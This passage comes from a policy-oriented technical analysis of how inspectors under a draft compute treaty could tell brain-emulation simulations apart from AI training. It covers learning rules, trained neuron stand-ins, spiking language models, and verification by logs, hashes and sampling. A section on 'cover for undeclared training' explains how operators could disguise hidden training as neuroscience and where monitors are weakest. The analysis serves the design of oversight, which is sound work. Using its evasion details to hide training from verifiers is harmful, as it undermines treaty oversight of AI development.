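Adjusting an existing model takes far fewer computing resources, presumably because the model needs only small changes. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard and Kochenderfer, 2026) describes fine-tuning models with up to 30 billion weights without storing activations, gradients or optimizer averages. On one sentence-sentiment test, a 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned this way did slightly better than with backpropagation. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) reports that a training step on a 14-billion-weight model took only 1.16% longer than the same amount of inference.

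These figures weaken two arguments from earlier sections. Rahman and Tajdari's threefold difference between training and inference disappears when a training step consists almost entirely of inference. The memory limit is also looser, because the 10 gigabytes left free on an H100 full of synapses could hold about 600 million weights for ordinary training, but about 5 billion for forward-only training at 2 bytes each. However, fine-tuning that stays below 10^22 operations needs no permission under the draft treaty, so failing to detect it would do the treaty little harm.

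### Which marks of training remain

The methods differ in which of the usual marks of AI training they leave on the hardware:

| Method | Backward pass | Separate optimizer update | Exchange between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDP | No | No | Spikes |
| Three-factor rule with reward | No | No | Spikes and a reward signal |
| e-prop | No | In some versions | Spikes and error signals |
| Predictive coding | Repeated rounds of settling | Yes | Gradients, if chips share a batch |
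| Evolution strategies | No | Yes, but brief | Scores |
| Surrogate gradients | Yes | Yes | Gradients, if chips share a batch |

On a GPU, predictive coding might still be fairly easy to recognise as AI, because its settling consists of large matrix products. E-prop in a sparse spiking network would probably look like any other simulation with plasticity. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues found that NEST ran slower with plasticity than with fixed connections, and slower with e-prop than with STDP. But a verifier couldn't identify the rule from speed alone without knowing how fast the network should run.

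All six methods write to the weights repeatedly, and all except STDP need a signal of error or success. With any of the six, an operator who wants the system to learn a particular skill has to choose inputs that teach it. But a simulation of a mouse learning a maze for a reward has all of these features too. They show that a system is learning, but the verifier still has to decide whether that learning legally counts as training.

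### Is a learning emulation a training run?

Under the draft treaty, a learning emulation is much closer to AI training than a simulation with fixed connections is. Scher and colleagues count systems that learn from experience and improve their performance as AI. They define parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", which describes synaptic strengths well. The only doubt is whether the program optimizes those parameters. E-prop clearly does. A reward rule probably does, since the draft lists reinforcement learning as a form of training. STDP on its own has no stated goal, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it optimizes anything.

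This definition would cover a lot of harmless neuroscience. In AI training, the forward pass counts towards the total, so an inspector might well count every operation of a simulation whose plasticity is always on. On the earlier estimate, a human emulation could legally keep learning for only about three months of simulated time. Long before that, the operator could use only techniques on the approved list, which might not include any plasticity rules.

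The counting method could make this worse. The draft converts operations into 16-bit equivalents if that gives a higher total. The draft doesn't specify the conversion, but its measure of chip capacity scales with the number of bits, and on that scale one 64-bit operation counts as four 16-bit operations. A simulation that included plasticity, was as demanding as the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, and ran entirely in 64-bit arithmetic would then reach 10^22 operations in about four days instead of 16.

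It's also unclear whether a scanned brain would fall under the stricter limit for models that predate the treaty, because the definitions don't cover this case. Most of an adult brain's learning happened before the scan, but not in a computer, and the emulation itself might be new.

The definition may be too narrow in other respects. An operator could argue that STDP optimizes nothing, yet choose inputs that produce a useful network. Some learning might also occur through changes in the network's activity or its neurons' firing thresholds while the synapses stay the same. The draft excludes prompting from its list of methods for creating frontier models because prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, and the operator could claim that this kind of learning does too.

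An exemption for "biologically plausible learning" would be a mistake, because researchers describe e-prop and predictive coding that way. Scher and colleagues chose a wide definition of AI partly because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop methods just outside it. It would be safer to keep that definition and have the treaty's technical body exempt particular simulations, based on their plasticity rule, their inputs and the source of any error signal.

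### What a verifier could ask for

Many experiments don't need continuous learning. The operator could turn plasticity on only during declared periods, and the verifier could use the checks for fixed connections at all other times. For the learning periods, the verifier could ask for a declared learning rule, records of inputs and weight changes, and tests of what the network can do.

The declaration should give the learning rule's formula and the origin of every quantity in it. The origin of the third factor is the most informative. In an emulation, simulated dopamine neurons might produce this factor in response to events in the simulated world, whereas e-prop derives it by subtracting a target from the network's output. Inspectors could find that subtraction in the code, but they would have more trouble with burst-dependent plasticity, where the error signal is part of the spiking activity,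 or with a simulated environment that rewards the skills an AI developer wants.

A verifier can check weight changes without re-running the whole network. Under STDP, a synapse's change depends only on when its two neurons fired. With a trustworthy record of the spikes, the verifier can pick synapses at random, recompute their changes and compare the results with the saved weights. For e-prop, the verifier also needs the record of the error signals and has to recompute each receiving neuron's voltage from that neuron's recorded inputs. If the operator had changed one synapse in 10,000 by some other method, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking that sample takes little computation for STDP, because a neuron in the microcircuit fires only about 276,000 times in a simulated day.

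Recorded spikes matter here because learning adds to the chaos problem. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues compared two implementations of e-prop that should have given identical results. Tiny rounding differences changed the gradients and then the weights, until a neuron fired in one run but not in the other. The networks still learned about equally well, but their spikes no longer matched. A verifier who re-ran such a simulation without the recorded spikes would therefore find many mismatches even if nobody had cheated.

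Simulations with learning rules need more storage, because the operator must save the synapses at every checkpoint instead of just once. At 4 bytes per weight, each checkpoint of the microcircuit grows from 20 megabytes to about 1.2 gigabytes. A network with 100 trillion synapses would need 400 terabytes per checkpoint for its weights, and about twice that if every synapse also had an eligibility trace. CerebroSim's method of regenerating connections from a random seed wouldn't work once each synapse had its own history.

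If the declared rule approximates a gradient, however, the operator can pass the check on weight changes by training exactly as declared.

A log of everything the network receives would help a verifier most when the inputs are text. At six operations per weight per token, a 7-billion-weight model reaches the 10^22-operation threshold after about 240 billion tokens. A person reading 300 words a minute without a break would need more than 1,100 years to read that many. An emulation that receives text at a human pace is therefore not learning language the way a large language model does. The comparison is weaker if the emulation runs faster than real time, or if many copies pool what they learn. It is of little use for images or simulated worlds, and a verifier who sees only patterns of spikes may not know what they represent.

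**Abilities.** The verifier could test a saved copy of the network before and after learning. If a mouse cortex simulation began to predict English text, that would need an explanation. The test has to measure the change in ability, because an emulated human would do well on language tests without any training on the computer. The verifier also needs a way to give the network questions and read its answers, which may not exist for simulated tissue. A poor score is only weak evidence that no AI training took place, since the operator may have trained a skill that nobody tested, or one that appears only when inputs are in a code the verifier doesn't know.

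## Simulations built from trained components

A trained component is any part of a simulation whose parameters come from machine learning. These parameters may be set before the simulation runs, whereas a plasticity rule changes the simulation during the run. A trained component can be a short list of synapse strengths, a stand-in for a neuron, or the whole model. Making one is a form of training, and running one can look like AI inference.

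### Fitting what anatomy leaves out

An electron-microscope map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong a synapse is or how fast a cell's voltage leaks away. The fruit-fly brain model described at the start (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*) used values from earlier research for all but one of these parameters. Most of the model's success came from the wiring. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated a feeding motor neuron in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. Machine learning played a small part, since a classifier had predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from microscope images. This was done before the simulation began, so a monitor would detect only ordinary spike delivery.

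Other researchers find the missing values by gradient descent. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type share their properties, so the model has only 734 unknown values. The researchers trained the network to estimate motion in 23 sequences from an animated film. They trained it together with a decoder, a small conventional network that converted its activity into motion estimates. They used no recordings of neural activity, but the trained models together correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. These were all the cell types whose preference had been established by experiment.

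Training took about 250,000 updates, and the researchers produced 50 versions of the model. Together, the 50 versions needed roughly 10^17 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's lower threshold. The decoder probably accounted for more of these operations than the simulated neurons did.

Fitting detailed neurons takes much more work. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) present *Jaxley*, a simulator that can work backwards through the equations for ion channels and branching cells. They tested it on 2,000 detailed neurons with 1 million synapses. On one A100, simulating 200 milliseconds of activity took 21 seconds, and computing the gradient for 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Without a backward pass, they would have had to rerun the simulation after changing each parameter in turn, which would have taken more than two years.

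With 3.92 million state variables and 8,000 steps, the full history for the backward pass would take up 125 gigabytes at 4 bytes per value, more than an A100 can hold. Jaxley therefore saves only some of the states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. Saving the states at every 90th step, for example, would cut the history to about 3 gigabytes but add roughly one more simulation's worth of computation. Across their tests, Deistler and colleagues found that computing a gradient took 3 to 20 times as long as running the simulation alone.

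Fitting has all three phases of a training step, but they look different from a language model's. The optimizer would need less than a tenth of a millisecond to update 3.2 million parameters, which is far too short to show up as the dip in current that the power classifier's extra rule uses. Each gradient takes 144 seconds, so the steps also repeat much too slowly for the data-centre power detector. In the fly model, the simulated network's work is mainly scattered memory access, even during training. A monitor could easily mistake this kind of fitting for an ordinary simulation.

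Gradient-free fitting would be even harder to recognise, because it consists only of simulations. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best parameter sets, needed almost ten times as many simulations as gradient descent to fit a neuron with 19 parameters. With 1,390 parameters, the genetic algorithm's error after 500 rounds was about 100 times that of gradient descent after 100 rounds.

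The draft treaty's definition of training has no exception for fitting, and the fly network probably counts as an AI because it performs a standard computer-vision task. Current projects are far too small for this to matter, but one at mouse scale might be large enough. If it used as many updates as the fly model, each on four 0.8-second clips, it would simulate about nine days of activity. Including the extra computation for gradients, the low estimate for a mouse brain gives 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 operations, which would need no permission. At the level of detail used in the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, the total would be 5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^24 operations, which could exceed the treaty's absolute limit.

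### Trained stand-ins for neurons

To avoid the computation needed to solve a detailed neuron's equations at every step, a researcher can simulate the neuron once with many different inputs, train a network to predict its output, and use that network in the larger simulation.

Beniaguev, Segev and London introduced the best-known version in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a large cell from rat cortex, millisecond by millisecond. Their network scored about 0.99 at ranking moments with a spike above moments without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they removed NMDA receptors from the cell model, a single hidden layer was enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies the same method to human cells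 and finds them harder to imitate than rat cells at every network depth tested. An emulation of a human brain might therefore need larger networks to stand in for its cells.

The early networks had millions of weights. Spieler and colleagues later matched the same neuron with fewer than 10,000 in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). A stand-in with 5 million weights, running in one-millisecond steps, performs about 10^10 operations per simulated second. The simulation on Fugaku used about 2.6 × 10^10 for each of its detailed neurons, so a large stand-in's main advantage is that GPUs do this kind of arithmetic very fast. A stand-in with 10,000 weights needs only about 2 × 10^7 operations, over 1,000 times fewer than each neuron on Fugaku.

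While the operator trains a stand-in, a monitor would see detailed simulation followed by ordinary AI training. The training takes little computation. At six operations per weight per step, a network with 5 million weights could learn from about 10,000 years of a neuron's activity before its training reached 10^22 operations.

The finished simulation would probably look like inference mixed with spike delivery. Thousands of neurons of the same type can share one set of weights, so the program can process them together as large matrix products. The matrix units would be busy for part of every step, so a verifier could no longer treat their activity as a sign that something other than neural simulation was running.

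### Models that only predict activity

A trained model can also replace the entire simulation. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to video. The largest part, the core, turns video into 512 visual features at each point in the image. Each neuron then has a readout, made up of a position in the image and one weight for each feature. They trained the core for 102,400 updates on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the smaller parts to new mice. The new models passed a target level of accuracy with less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes.

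The model contains no neurons that exchange spikes, so it isn't a brain emulation under the strict definition, however well it predicts. On a chip, it should look like any other video model, running training while the operator builds it and inference when it is used.

Neuroscientists also use these models to design stimuli. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers record a mouse's responses to thousands of images, train a predictor on them, and use it to create new images to show to the same neurons. Researchers usually create such an image by repeatedly computing how the predicted response would change with each pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly. Each repetition takes a forward and a backward pass, but the model's weights stay the same. Deistler and colleagues used gradients similarly to alter a picture of a handwritten 6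 until their simulated neurons classified it as a 4. A verifier who relied on backward passes alone would mistake both procedures for training.

### Language models that spike

A program described as "spiking" is not necessarily a neural simulation. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted the language model Qwen2.5-7B into two models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They trained each on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

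The spikes are a way of rounding numbers. For a set of activations x, the program computes a threshold and divides by it:

V = mean(|x|)/k

spike count = round(x/V)

The constant k controls the number of spikes. If the activations have an average size of 0.5 and k is 2, the threshold is 0.25, and an activation of 0.8 becomes 3 spikes. On a specialised brain-inspired chip, those spikes could occur one after another and replace multiplications with additions. A GPU stores the number 3 and multiplies matrices as usual. During training, the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. The main benchmark results come from versions that didn't use spikes.

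At the usual six operations per weight per token, training the smaller model took about 6 × 10^21 operations. The larger one uses about 12 billion weights per token, so training it took a little over 10^22, enough to need permission under the draft treaty. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted a smaller language model in under 7,000 A100-hours, including a version that handles images. They explain that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training because their behaviour over time is hard to compute in parallel. To build a large spiking language model, they removed much of what makes a spiking simulation recognisable on a chip.

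A permit for "spiking neural networks" would also cover language models. A better permit would define the allowed work as advancing model neurons through time, with a declared source for the wiring.

### Cover for undeclared training

Once a permit allows trained components, hidden AI training becomes easier to explain away. An operator could attribute heavy use of matrix units to trained networks that stand in for neurons, backward passes to stimulus design, and optimizer updates to model fitting. These explanations are useful as cover because they might well be true.

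The loss of evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal if training is hidden) / P(signal if the work is honest)

Suppose the odds of hidden training are 1 to 1,000, and such training always keeps the matrix units busy. If only 1% of honest simulations also keep them busy, observing busy matrix units raises the odds to 1 to 10. If half of honest simulations keep them busy because they contain dense trained components, the odds rise only to 1 to 500, and the verifier has little reason to investigate.

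Fitting new readouts to a frozen core is a particularly awkward case because it resembles training a small set of added weights, the disguise that both the telemetry and the power classifiers were worst at detecting. It is still unknown how well either would do on a neural simulation.

The type of signal may no longer separate honest fitting from AI training, but the scale still can:

| Model | Numbers adjusted in training | Training data |
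|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina, fitted with Jaxley | 607 | 15,000 pairs of images and recordings |
| Fly visual network | 734, plus the decoder | 23 film sequences |
| Mouse visual cortex predictor | At least 34 million | Over 900 minutes of recordings |
| SpikingBrain, smaller model | 7 billion | About 150 billion tokens |

(The figure for the mouse cortex counts only the readout weights.)

A permit should therefore limit the size of trained components and the computation used to make them. A general permission for "machine learning used in neuroscience" would also allow a language model.

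### Conditions on trained components

If fitting counted as training, the operator would declare the data, the number of adjustable parameters and the operations used, and would get a fixed allowance of operations. An allowance of 10^20 operations, 1% of the draft treaty's lower threshold, would cover the fly project about 1,000 times over. One H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second would use it up in about three days. The verifier would have to add up the allowances of related operators, because 100 allowances together would reach the threshold.

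Most laboratories would face some paperwork and have less freedom to experiment. Researchers often can't predict how many attempts a fit will take. Deistler and colleagues ran 1,000 fits in parallel to match recordings from real neurons, and Wang and colleagues first tried many model designs on a separate set of mice. An allowance measured in chip-hours would be much harsher, because fitting often uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Large, detailed models would exceed the allowance and need the same approval as AI training.

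**Freezing and fingerprinting.** Once a component is trained, the operator could freeze its weights and give the verifier a hash of them. The verifier could later check random memory snapshots against the hash. Wang and colleagues already freeze their core for scientific reasons, so this would require little change from them, but each new mouse needs its own readouts, which add about 5 million weights to register for 10,000 neurons. A simulation with a plasticity rule couldn't freeze its synapses, but it could freeze its stand-ins for neurons.

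A matching hash shows that a component hasn't changed, but not what it does or whether the chip's memory also holds an undeclared model. The verifier can check where a small component came from by re-running all of its training, instead of sampling segments as with a language model. Retraining one version of the fly network would take only about 2 × 10^15 operations. The laboratory would have to keep its data, code and random seeds, and share them with the verifier. That is easy when the data are published film clips, but much harder when they are confidential recordings from human patients.

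If operators did all their fitting on separate machines, the verifier could treat any optimizer update on the simulation cluster as a violation. This would restore much of the evidence lost when simulations include trained components. It would also be fairly easy at present, because a laboratory can fit many models on a single GPU, well below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, and then move the frozen models to a monitored cluster.

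The separation would hurt experiments that alternate between fitting and running. In the stimulus-design study, the researchers had to train their predictor and create the images while they could still record from the same neurons. Waiting for an inspector to approve each transfer could ruin such an experiment. The simulation cluster would also have to allow backward passes for stimulus design, or the laboratory would have to design stimuli on the fitting machine too. Models too large for a small machine would need a second monitored cluster, which few neuroscience groups could afford.

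Inspectors could examine a simulator once and let operators run only that version. But Jaxley is built on the machine-learning framework JAX, and approving Jaxley alone would achieve little if operators could still use the rest of JAX. The verifier would need to approve the complete compiled program. For a cluster that only runs simulations, the operator could compile the program without a backward pass.

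Researchers change their code often, and Jaxley's users keep adding new ion channels and synapse models. If each addition needed a fresh inspection, a change that took a weekend to write could take months to approve. A fixed list of neuron models, like the one NEST users choose from, would reduce the delay if it came with a simple format for adding equations, but it would exclude some unusual research. Approving the code also doesn't check the weights, because a program that multiplies matrices for a simulated neuron can do the same for a language model. The verifier would still need fingerprints and a limit on the size of each component.
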